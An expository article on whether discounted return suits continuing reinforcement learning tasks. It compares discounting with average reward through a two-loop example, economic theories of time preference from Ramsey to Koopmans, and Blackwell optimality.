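# Is Discounted Return a Genuine Objective for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks?

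## Continuing tasks and two ways of scoring a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward after each action. It learns from experience how to collect as much reward as it can. An action that brings a high reward now may lead to lower rewards later, so researchers need a rule for combining rewards that arrive at different times. For continuing tasks, which never end, they choose between two such rules. Discounting gives each reward a smaller weight the later it arrives, then adds up the weighted rewards. The average-reward criterion weights all rewards equally and takes the mean per step.

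Most reinforcement learning researchers discount future rewards. Since the 1990s, and most sharply in 2018 and 2019, some researchers have argued that discounting fails to define a best policy when the agent cannot represent every policy. Others have defended discounting, and the dispute depends on a few definitions.

### The decision problem

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. For each action in each state, it specifies the expected reward and the probability of moving to each possible next state. A distribution μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

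In an episodic task, the interaction is divided into separate runs, and the environment resets after each one. In chess, for example, every game starts afresh, so a blunder can lose at most one game. In a continuing task, the agent acts forever and the environment never resets. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (Naik, 2024) describes a Mars rover that damages a sensor when it hits a rock and has to make all its later trips with the damaged sensor. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives more ordinary examples, such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre, and adds that many tasks with extremely long episodes are "episodic in name only".

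A continuing task is different from continual learning, which means adapting to a world whose rules change, and from a continuous problem, which has states or actions that vary smoothly, like a steering angle. A continuing task may have either feature or neither.

The natural score for an episodic task is the sum of the rewards in an episode. In a continuing task, that sum usually has no finite value. If one agent earns 1 on every step and another earns 2, the second is always ahead, but both totals go to infinity, so the infinite totals cannot be used to rank them. Some totals do not even go to infinity. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

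### Discounted value

Discounting repairs the sum with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The discounted value of a state s under a policy π is

$$v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots \mid S_0 = s\right],$$

where R₁ is the reward for the first step out of s. The first reward counts in full, the next counts γ times its size, and a reward k steps after the first counts γ to the power k. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so bounded rewards always give a finite value. At γ = 0.9 the agents earning 1 and 2 per step have values of 10 and 20, and the comparison works again.

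The discount factor also determines how much the distant future matters. A reward 50 steps after the first keeps about half a percent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 60 percent at γ = 0.99.

Discounted value belongs to a state, so a problem with a thousand states gives each policy a thousand discounted values. Textbooks and papers usually handle this by defining a policy π* as optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state at once:

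$$v_{\pi^*}^\gamma(s) \ge v_\pi^\gamma(s) \quad \text{for all states } s \text{ and all policies } \pi.$$

Naik and colleagues credit Bellman and Dreyfus with proving, in 1959, that there is always a policy that achieves the highest possible value in every state at once. The intuition is that when a policy can choose freely in each state, switching to a better action in one state raises that state's value and cannot lower the value of any other. The policy can therefore be improved this way until no better action remains in any state.

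Another version boils the list down to one number by averaging the discounted values over the starting distribution:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s).$$

This is the start-state objective. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines its discounted criterion as the expected discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory, and rewrites it as 1/(1 − γ) times a mean reward. The mean weights each state by its discounted share of time, in which a visit at step t counts γ to the power t, so earlier visits count more.

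### Average reward and differential value

The average reward of a policy, which operations researchers call its gain, is the long-run expected reward per step:

$$\bar r(\pi, s) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t \mid S_0 = s\right].$$

The average reward has no discount factor γ, so a reward on step one million has the same weight as a reward on step one. A finite run of high or low rewards at the start does not affect the limit.

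There is an equivalent formula in terms of where the agent spends its time. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the stationary distribution, the long-run share of steps that the policy spends in state s, and let $r_\pi(s)$ be the expected reward on the next step from s. Then

$$\bar r(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s).$$

The distribution $d_\pi$ is called "stationary" because if the agent's state has this distribution now, it has the same distribution after one more step. A state that the agent leaves for good has a share of zero.

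The second formula omits the starting state, which is valid only if the policy's average reward is the same from every starting state. Naik gives a small MDP with two separate loops and a policy that earns +1 per step if the agent starts in the left loop and −1 per step if it starts in the right one. Researchers usually exclude such cases by assuming that the problem is unichain, meaning that every policy has a single recurrent set, a group of states that the agent keeps returning to forever. The average is then the same from every start, whereas in a multichain problem such as Naik's it can differ.

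To find a best policy, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) instead assume, in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. This guarantees that the highest achievable average reward is the same from every starting state, though a bad policy may still get stuck in different places depending on where it starts.

An average alone does not tell an agent which state it would rather be in, since in a unichain problem all states share it. The differential value, or bias in operations research, supplies the difference. It is how much more total reward a state yields than the average rate would give:

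$$\tilde v_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t - \bar r(\pi) \mid S_0 = s\right].$$

Subtracting the average reward from each reward removes the part of the sum that grows without limit. If the policy moves through its states in a fixed cycle, the running total of these differences keeps oscillating, so the definition uses the long-run mean of the running totals. The values are positive for some states and negative for others, and their mean, weighted by the time spent in each state, is zero.

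### One choice, two loops

Naik and colleagues use a problem that shows how the two criteria can rank policies differently. The agent has a choice only in state 0, where it can go left or right. Each direction takes it around a loop back to state 0, where it chooses again, forever. The left loop gives a reward of +1 immediately, while the right loop gives +2, but only at the end.

The exact timing matters for the arithmetic. The caption to their figure places the +2 "after five time steps". Wan and colleagues, who reuse the problem under the name Two Loop task, give average rewards of 0.2 for always going left and 0.4 for always going right. Those rates are 1/5 and 2/5, so both loops take five steps and the +2 falls on the fifth transition. It arrives four steps after the +1 would have, and its weight is γ⁴. (A full five steps of delay between the two rewards would need a right-hand loop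 of six steps, and the average there would be one third.)

From state 0, one trip round the left loop is worth 1 and one trip round the right loop is worth 2γ⁴. Each later trip is worth the same again, shrunk by γ⁵, so the discounted values over the whole future are

$$v_{\text{left}}^\gamma(0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^5}, \qquad v_{\text{right}}^\gamma(0) = \frac{2\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}.$$

They are equal when γ⁴ = 1/2, which puts the switching point at γ = 2^(−1/4), or about 0.841.

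| Discount factor | Value of always going left | Value of always going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.841 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 |

The best discounted policy goes left when γ is below 0.841 and right when it is above. The average rewards stay at 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, because they don't depend on γ. An agent that tosses a fair coin at state 0 to choose its direction averages 0.3.

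The states do not disagree with one another here. The problem has nine states, and at any given γ all nine rank the two policies the same way, since every path leads back to state 0. What changes the ranking is the discount factor alone. (For discount factors close enough to 1, discounting and averaging agree on the best policy in this problem, a pattern that Blackwell's work of 1962 made general.)

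Differential values compare states under one policy, but they cannot rank two policies whose average rewards differ, as the same loops show. Under the left policy, the rewards minus the average are 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The running totals are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and their mean, 0.4, is the differential value of state 0. Under the right policy, the same calculation gives −0.8, because the agent at state 0 is as far as it can be from its next reward. The worse policy therefore has the higher differential value at state 0.

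### Tables, parameters and rankings

With nine states, an agent can store its policy as a table with one entry per state. A data centre with 20 temperature sensors, each with ten possible readings, would have 10²⁰ states, too many to list or visit. The designer therefore uses function approximation, which represents values or policies with fewer parameters than there are states. The cooling controller might be a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold, which has 21 parameters, or a neural network with many more.

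States then share parameters. Increasing one sensor's weight changes the action in a huge number of states at once, including some where the old action was better. Sharing is useful because what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states it has never visited. But it also means that the chosen parameters cannot express most conceivable policies. The policies they can express are called representable. Suppose two states share all their parameters, so the agent must act the same way in both. With two actions, there are four deterministic policies, but only two are representable. If the best policy takes different actions in the two states, the agent must look for the best representable policy instead.

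Finding the best remaining policy requires a way to compare policies. Naik's (2024) lecture *Demystifying Discounting* gives an example with four states in which policy A has the higher discounted value in states 1 and 2, and policy B has the higher value in states 3 and 4. Under the rule "at least as good in every state", A and B are unranked rather than tied. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial order. A total order ranks every pair of policies, allowing ties, and any score that gives each policy a single number produces a total order.

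By this standard, state-by-state discounted value gives a partial order, and the start-state objective gives a total one. Average reward gives a total order in a unichain problem. In a multichain problem it has one value per starting state, as discounted value does, so it can also leave pairs of policies unranked. A partial order can still have one best policy or several tied for best, and Bellman and Dreyfus's theorem guarantees this for discounted value when every policy is available.

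### A problem and a method for solving it

In mathematics, an optimisation problem consists of a set of candidates and a function that assigns each candidate a number. Together they define what counts as a good answer but not how to find one, and several methods may work for the same problem.

Q-learning, one of the best-known methods in the field, shows why the line is hard to draw for γ. The agent keeps an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and arriving in state S′, it adjusts the estimate:

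$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\right].$$

It then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, which researchers call acting greedily. The step size α, which controls how far each experience moves the estimate, is a setting of the method, and an engineer who halves it doesn't change the warehouse's purpose. The reward R is part of the task. The discount factor γ appears in the same line, but it is less clear whether it belongs to the method or the task. Wan and colleagues' average-reward counterpart, Differential Q-learning, drops γ and subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from R.

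Naik and colleagues describe acting greedily on discounted values as "a solution method, not a problem definition". They also point out that the choice of γ can change which policy such methods produce, as it does in the two-loop problem.

*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) says that most leading algorithms optimise a discounted sum, although researchers usually judge them by total or average reward, and it calls the discounted objective a "crutch" in such cases. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) goes further and calls discounted formulations often ill-suited to continuing tasks. But the habit of measuring averages does not prove that nobody wants a discounted sum, since a firm that pays interest on its debts has a reason to want its money early.

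Suppose an agent in the two-loop problem uses γ = 0.8 and learns the policy that maximizes discounted return, which is to go left forever. It earns 0.2 per step, half of the 0.4 available. Whether the agent has failed depends on the role of the discount factor. If γ is part of the task, the agent has done exactly what it was asked to do, but if γ is a setting of the learning method, it was set too low and the agent has failed.

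## Discounting as a preference over time, 1928 to 1972

Suppose the owner of the agent in the two-loop problem insists that γ = 0.8 is part of the task. The owner is certain of both reward streams, knows that neither will ever end, and cannot lend or invest a reward that comes early. If the owner still prefers the left stream, the discount factor describes something the owner wants. An engineer who raised it to 0.9 would then be changing the goal, just as they would by changing a reward.

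Economists call this attitude time preference. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes it from time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a later outcome, including doubt about whether it will arrive. A task can therefore have a discount factor even if nobody is impatient. Money now may be worth more because it can earn interest, or the process may stop before the later reward comes. Impatience, interest and the risk of stopping support different values of γ, and each needs a separate justification.

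### An objection and a formula

The best-known attack on time preference comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lives forever and added up its enjoyments over time, giving later ones the same weight as earlier ones. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

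To compare plans whose undiscounted totals are infinite, Ramsey measured how far each moment's enjoyment fell short of "Bliss", the highest rate of enjoyment that the community could reach or approach, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall. That total can be finite if the community closes the gap fast enough. Differential value also subtracts a benchmark, but it uses the policy's own average reward instead of the best attainable rate. Ramsey calculated, as an illustration, that a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

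Later in the same paper, he also worked out the discounted case. He argued that the discount rate must be constant if successive generations are to share one set of preferences. Suppose people in 1928 applied a higher rate to the first fifty years than to later ones. They would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher one.

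Ramsey had discounted the future in an earlier, private after-dinner talk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023). The *Notes* endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and the paper concerned a public one. The ethical objection is weaker for a person who gives up only their own later enjoyment than for a nation, because the people who lose when a nation discounts are often not the people who decide.

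In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson published the formula that became standard. A person facing consumption c₀ now, c₁ next period and so on up to period T values the whole stream at

$$U = \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k u(c_k), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1+\rho},$$

where u is the utility of one period's consumption and ρ is the rate of time preference. With rewards in place of utilities and no final period, this is discounted value.

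*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues that Samuelson mainly wanted a way to measure utility, and that choice over time was a by-product. Frederick and colleagues quote him calling it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and denying that the model had any connection with welfare. Economists nonetheless adopted it almost at once, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policies. Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to the model's simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

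### Plans that survive the passing of time

Samuelson's weights shrink by the same proportion at every step. An impatient person could use other weights, such as 1/(1 + k) for a delay of k days, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If this person is offered 10 in five days or 15 in six, the weighted values are 10/6, or 1.67, and 15/7, or 2.14, so the person plans to wait for the 15. Five days later, the 10 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 15 is a day away and counts as 7.5. The person now takes the 10, abandoning the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. With Samuelson's weights and γ = 0.9, the later prize is always worth 1.35 times as much as the earlier one, however far away the pair is, so the person keeps to the plan.

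Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the general result. Let λ(k) be the weight on a delay of k periods, with λ(0) = 1. Seen from k periods before the earlier of two neighbouring dates, their relative weight is λ(k+1)/λ(k). As the dates come closer, k falls. A person who keeps reconsidering will always confirm the old plan only if this ratio never changes. If the ratio is γ at every delay, then

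$$\lambda(k) = \gamma^k.$$

In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

The proof covers weights that depend on delay. Strotz points out that a weight tied to a calendar date, such as a special weight on champagne on a birthday, stays the same as the date approaches, so it does not cause the person to change plans.

The proof gives a reason to choose γᵏ over 1/(1 + k), which settles the shape of the discount but not the value of γ. The ratio is also constant when γ = 1, so a person who weights all periods equally keeps to a plan too. So does a person who ranks streams by average reward, because removing the first few rewards from an endless stream doesn't change its average. Consistency therefore gives no reason to choose γ = 0.99 over equal weights.

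Strotz did not believe that people naturally discount at a constant rate. He supposed that most are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. Those who foresee their own lapses may commit themselves in advance, for example by joining a savings club that pays low interest. He also argued against Ramsey that if infinitely many generations must share a fixed stock of some resource, weighting them equally yields no usable plan, because each generation's equal share would be zero.

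### Koopmans's axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans approached the matter from the other end. Instead of writing down a formula and asking whether people obey it, he listed conditions on preferences and worked out what they imply. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered programmes, each of which lists what a person or a society consumes in every period forever, and a utility function that ranks them. He made five assumptions:

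- Continuity: a slight change in a programme changes its utility only slightly.
- Sensitivity: the first period can make a difference. At least two programmes differ only in their first period and have different utilities.
- No complementarity between periods: the ranking of two first periods does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of two futures does not depend on what came first.
- Stationarity: if two programmes have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
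- Boundedness: there is a best programme and a worst one.

Koopmans's derivation of discounting relies mostly on the axiom of stationarity. The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, part of an online history of economic thought, illustrates the axiom with a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow and must therefore also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

Koopmans proved that the five assumptions together imply impatience for broad classes of programmes, although impatience is not one of them. Deriving the full discounted sum requires a stronger independence condition, that trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on later periods. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) fixed technical faults in Koopmans' 1960 and 1972 papers and gave a complete proof, which runs roughly as follows.

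Stationarity extends the independence of the first two periods to every later pair of neighbours, because putting the same period in front of two programmes preserves their ranking. With enough overlapping groups of independent periods, an existing theorem allows the utility of a programme x₁, x₂, x₃, … to be written as a sum with one term per period:

$$V_1(x_1) + V_2(x_2) + V_3(x_3) + \cdots$$

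Now put the same period in front of every programme. Consumption that V₁ used to score moves to V₂, what V₂ scored moves to V₃, and so on. By stationarity the ranking stays the same. Two sums that rank all programmes identically can differ only in their units and in added constants, so each V must be the previous one multiplied by a fixed number γ. Writing u for V₁ gives

$$u(x_1) + \gamma\, u(x_2) + \gamma^2 u(x_3) + \cdots$$

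It remains to show that γ is below 1. Let R(α) be the utility of consuming α in every period. The first period contributes u(α), and the rest is the same programme one period later, so

$$R(\alpha) = u(\alpha) + \gamma R(\alpha).$$

If γ were 1, u(α) would be zero for every α, so first-period consumption could not matter, which contradicts sensitivity. If γ were above 1, R(α) would equal u(α) divided by a negative number. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare this to someone who prefers cake to bread on any finite number of days but prefers bread forever to cake forever. They rule out this case by assuming that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences.

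The step that rules out γ = 1 depends on R(α) being finite. Impatience thus comes partly from requiring every constant programme to have a finite score. An agent that earns 1 forever has an infinite undiscounted total, so undiscounted totals fail this requirement. A critic who ranks such streams another way, for instance by their averages, need not accept the requirement.

For anyone who accepts the axioms, γ is part of the goal. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that a person's preferences fix the discount factor uniquely, so an engineer is not free to adjust it. But the axioms permit every value between 0 and 1, and an engineer can learn the right one only from the person's choices.

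The assumption of independence is hard to defend for consumption. Whether someone wants Italian or Thai food tonight may well depend on what they ate last night. Frederick and colleagues quote Koopmans conceding that he could not claim "a high degree of realism" for it. *Time consistency and stationarity* adds that programmes which extend only into the future cannot represent a taste that depends on the past. A Markov decision process can avoid much of this difficulty if its state records last night's dinner, because the reward for tonight's meal can then depend on what was eaten the night before.

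A larger gap is that Koopmans's programmes are certain, a limitation that Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes in most axiomatic justifications of discounting. A policy in a Markov decision process usually has many possible reward streams, each with some probability. Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, show that a strong form of stationarity characterises discounted expected utility, which averages over these possibilities. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, considers Koopmans's foundation easy to adapt to discounted decision processes if one compares streams of expected rewards. This comparison ignores risk aversion, so an even chance of 1 or 4 beats a certain 2 because its mean is 2.5.

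Even with uncertainty included, these axioms rank streams. A policy produces a different stream from each starting state, so some pairs of policies can remain unranked even after γ is fixed.

### Equal treatment of every period

Ramsey's principle can also be stated as the axiom that swapping what happens in two periods leaves a stream as good as before. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond published a proof that this axiom conflicts with two other attractive conditions. The first is a stronger form of sensitivity, under which raising the utility of any single period makes a stream better. The second is continuity, under which a stream z is as good as a stream y if streams exactly as good as y come arbitrarily close to z in every period at once.

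An example shows the conflict. Let z be a stream that gives 0 in the first period and, somewhere later, every fraction between 0 and 1. Let y be the same stream with 1 in the first period, so y is better than z by sensitivity. We can rearrange y so that the first period gets 0.01, the period that had 0.01 gets 0.02, and so on, until the period that had 0.99 gets the 1. Under equal treatment, the rearranged stream is exactly as good as y, yet it differs from z by at most 0.01 in any period. Smaller steps make this difference as small as we like. By continuity, z must then be as good as y, which contradicts sensitivity.

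Discounted value escapes the conflict by giving up equal treatment. Average reward keeps equal treatment and gives up sensitivity, since, as Jonsson notes, it ignores improvements in any finite number of periods. (A theorem of 2003 shows that abandoning continuity does not help anyone who wants a numerical score for every stream.)

Discounting and not discounting both raise ethical problems. The HET Website describes a planner who can improve life permanently by starving the first generation. If one generation counts for nothing against an infinite future, the planner should do it, however small the lasting gain. A planner who discounts gives weight to the first generation, but can also approve a policy that will ruin the environment millions of years from now. The stakes are lower for a warehouse or a data centre, where an owner could reasonably care about a costly first month even though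 it wouldn't affect the long-run average.

### Money that earns interest

A firm with no impatience at all may still prefer early income. At an interest rate of r per step, 1 received now grows to (1 + r)ᵏ after k steps. Receiving 1 only after k steps is therefore worth 1/(1 + r)ᵏ today, and the discount factor is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

Ramsey warned against confusing the discount rate on money with the discount rate on utility. Anyone who can borrow and lend at rate r must discount money at r, whatever their tastes. Their discount rate on utility may be quite different, because an extra pound next year matters less to a person who expects to be richer by then.

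This justification applies to rewards that can be invested, such as a warehouse's profits. It does not apply to a comfortable room temperature, because nobody can invest an hour of comfort today and get more than an hour of comfort later.

The justification also ties γ to the length of a step. Suppose a data-centre controller acts every five minutes and its rewards are savings on the electricity bill. A year has 105,120 such steps, so an annual interest rate of 5 percent gives a γ of about 0.9999995. At γ = 0.99, a pound saved tomorrow, 288 steps away, would be worth about five and a half pence today, a far steeper discount than any ordinary interest rate implies.

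### A chance of stopping at each step

Uncertain survival is an older reason for discounting. Frederick and colleagues trace it to the Scottish economist John Rae, who observed in 1834 that people in dangerous occupations and unhealthy climates tended to spend freely. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley used the same idea in his 1953 stochastic games, in which players move between states and the game has some chance of ending after every move.

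Suppose that after each reward the process continues with probability γ and stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. Let N be the number of rewards the agent receives. It receives the first for certain, the second with probability γ, and the k-th with probability γ to the power k − 1. If stopping is independent of everything else, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(N \ge k)\,\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[R_k].$$

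The right-hand side is the discounted value. If every reward is 1, the left-hand side is the mean lifetime, which equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the agent lives for 100 steps on average. Half of these lifetimes end within 69 steps, and about one in twenty lasts longer than 300.

In the two-loop problem, a survival probability of γ = 0.8 per step gives an average life of five steps. An agent that goes right survives to collect its 2 with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so its first trip is worth 0.82 on average. Going left gives it a certain 1, so an agent that always goes left is neither mistaken nor impatient.

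This agent, though, probably does not face a continuing task. With γ below 1, the probability of surviving n steps falls to zero as n grows, so the process is certain to stop eventually. The agent maximises the undiscounted total reward over a finite life of random length. To represent a process that ends, Pitis adds a terminal state that repeats forever. If that state gives no reward and the agent enters it with probability 1 − γ on each step, γ becomes part of the description of the environment instead of the objective.

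A defender can reply that the agent's choices look the same as they would in an endless task. The risk of stopping is constant, so after 1,000 steps the expected number of remaining steps is still 100. The agent never approaches a known deadline, so it has no reason to act differently in later steps.

The owner may also start a new agent whenever one stops, so that the work goes on forever with a reset at every stop. On average, each agent earns the start-state objective J_γ and lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the long-run average reward is (1 − γ)J_γ. For any fixed γ, the discounted and average criteria therefore rank policies identically in this process. This agreement depends on the resets, which a continuing task by definition does not have.

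If the risk of stopping is real, someone can estimate it. For a controller that acts every five minutes, γ = 0.99 implies a mean life of 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. If the controller runs a data centre that its owner expects to last 15 years, γ should be about 0.9999994 at the same time step.

The risk must also be the same in every state and after every action for a single γ to describe it. A rover driving along the edge of a crater is more likely to be lost than one parked on flat ground, and an agent that applies the same γ to both situations has no reason to avoid the edge. Shapley's games allow the chance of stopping to depend on the state and the players' moves.

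## Blackwell's limit and the criteria built on it, 1962 to 1969

Some owners have none of these reasons to discount, but average reward may not suit them either, because rewards from a limited period don't affect it, however large they are.

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell published *Discrete dynamic programming*, a paper about controlling a system with finitely many states by periodically observing it and choosing an action. In the abstract (reprinted by the online archive Celebratio Mathematica), he credited a 1960 book by Ronald Howard with solving the discounted problem and called the undiscounted one "substantially more difficult". He treated the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones, asking which policy is best when γ is very close to 1 rather than setting it to 1.

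A policy π* is Blackwell-optimal if there is some number γ₀ below 1 such that

$$v_{\pi^*}^\gamma(s) \ge v_\pi^\gamma(s) \quad \text{for all } s, \text{ all } \pi \text{ and all } \gamma \text{ with } \gamma_0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

In the two-loop problem, always going right is Blackwell-optimal, because it is best at every γ from 0.841 upwards. An owner who wants the Blackwell-optimal policy doesn't have to choose between a γ of 0.9 and 0.999.

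Blackwell proved that every finite problem has such a policy. The best policy may change as the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999 to 0.9999, but it can't keep changing indefinitely as the factor approaches 1.

### Why the best policy stops changing

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out the standard proof. It starts with one deterministic policy π. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If P is the table of the policy's transition probabilities and r the list of its expected rewards, then

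$$v = r + \gamma P v, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (I - \gamma P)\,v = r,$$

where I is the identity matrix. With n states, this is a system of n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving such systems, gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants:

$$v(s) = \frac{\det A_s}{\det A}, \qquad A = I - \gamma P,$$

where A_s is A with the column for state s replaced by r. To compute a determinant, one only multiplies and adds the entries of the matrix, and each entry here is either a constant or a constant plus a multiple of γ. Both determinants are therefore polynomials in γ. The values in the two-loop problem, 1/(1 − γ⁵) and 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵), already have this form.

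The values of two policies at one state are both ratios of polynomials in γ, so their difference is too, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so the two values either agree at every γ or agree at only finitely many. For the two loops, the numerator is 1 − 2γ⁴, which has one root between 0 and 1.

A problem with n states and m actions has mⁿ deterministic policies. Because there are finitely many pairs of policies and finitely many states at which to compare them, there are finitely many crossings, and one of them, γ̄, is closest to 1. For any γ between γ̄ and 1, Bellman and Dreyfus's theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy is best from every state. That policy's lead over each other deterministic policy cannot change sign between γ̄ and 1, so it stays best throughout that range. Policies that randomise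 cannot overtake it, because at every γ some deterministic policy does at least as well as all of them.

Brown University's lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* give a shorter proof by contradiction. The proof starts with a sequence of discount factors that approaches 1. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, one of them must be best infinitely often along the sequence. If another policy also beat it infinitely often at some state, their values there would cross infinitely often, which is impossible because both values are ratios of polynomials in the discount factor. The longer proof, however, identifies the last crossing, which later researchers have tried to bound.

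The same reasoning applies at lower discount factors. Richard Smallwood showed in 1966 that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, with a single policy that is best throughout each one (recounted in Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*). The two-loop problem has two such intervals.

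### Problems the proof does not cover

The proof relies on there being finitely many policies, so it applies only to finite problems. Pitera and Stettner (2026) point out in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that with infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist unless the problem meets further conditions.

Some problems with infinitely many states do have a single rule that is best for all discount rates close enough to zero. The Brown notes describe a single server with two classes of customer, one of which pays more, and queues that can grow to any length. At some discount rates, the best rule may be never to serve the lower-paying customers, because the server cannot interrupt a job and a higher-paying customer might arrive and have to wait. But if the server has enough capacity for everyone, then for all discount rates close enough to zero,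 the best rule is to serve the higher-paying customers first and the others whenever no higher-paying customer is waiting.

Pitera and Stettner study owners who care about risk as well as the mean. They replace the mean of the total reward S with

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta S}\right],$$

where θ measures the owner's attitude to risk. Discounting makes later stakes smaller, and this owner is closer to neutral about small gambles than about large ones. The best discounted policy may therefore use a different rule at each step, even in the same state. There are infinitely many such policies, so Blackwell's counting argument fails. A weaker result survives in well-mixed problems: for any fixed step, once the discount factor is close enough to 1, an agent that used that step's rule forever would be optimal for the risk-sensitive average.

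### Discounted value near γ = 1

Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ shows how the limit is related to average reward. The weights on the rewards then add up to 1, so the result is a weighted mean. The first 100 rewards have 63 percent of the weight at γ = 0.99, about 10 percent at 0.999, and about 1 percent at 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed number of early rewards goes to zero, and in a finite problem the weighted mean tends to the average reward.

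A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore also maximises average reward. For every γ close enough to 1, its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. This inequality still holds after multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1.

The converse fails. *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan, 2017) gives a small example. An agent in state x can stay there and earn 1 per step, or move to state y, earning nothing for that step and 1 per step forever after. Every policy has an average reward of 1. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) and moving at once is worth γ/(1 − γ), a difference of 1 at every discount factor, so only the policy of staying is Blackwell-optimal. The average rewards are still equal because this difference, multiplied by 1 − γ, goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

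The lead does not disappear if we leave the discounted value as it is and separate it into parts. Each expected reward is the average reward plus a deviation from it. The averages contribute r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …), or r̄/(1 − γ), and the discounted deviations tend to the differential value. Hence

$$v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi,s)}{1-\gamma} + \tilde v_\pi(s) + e_\pi(\gamma,s),$$

where the last term goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper. It also works for rewards that cycle forever. A stream that alternates between +1 and −1 has a discounted value of 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2, and 1/2 is also the mean of its running totals, 1 and 0.

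The two-loop problem provides a check on the formula. State 0 has a differential value of 0.4 under the left policy and −0.8 under the right one. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms give 20 + 0.4 = 20.4 for going left and 40 − 0.8 = 39.2 for going right, both less than 0.005 from the exact values. Without the vanishing terms, the two policies would have equal values when 0.2/(1 − γ) = 1.2, which puts the switching point at 0.833 instead of the true 0.841.

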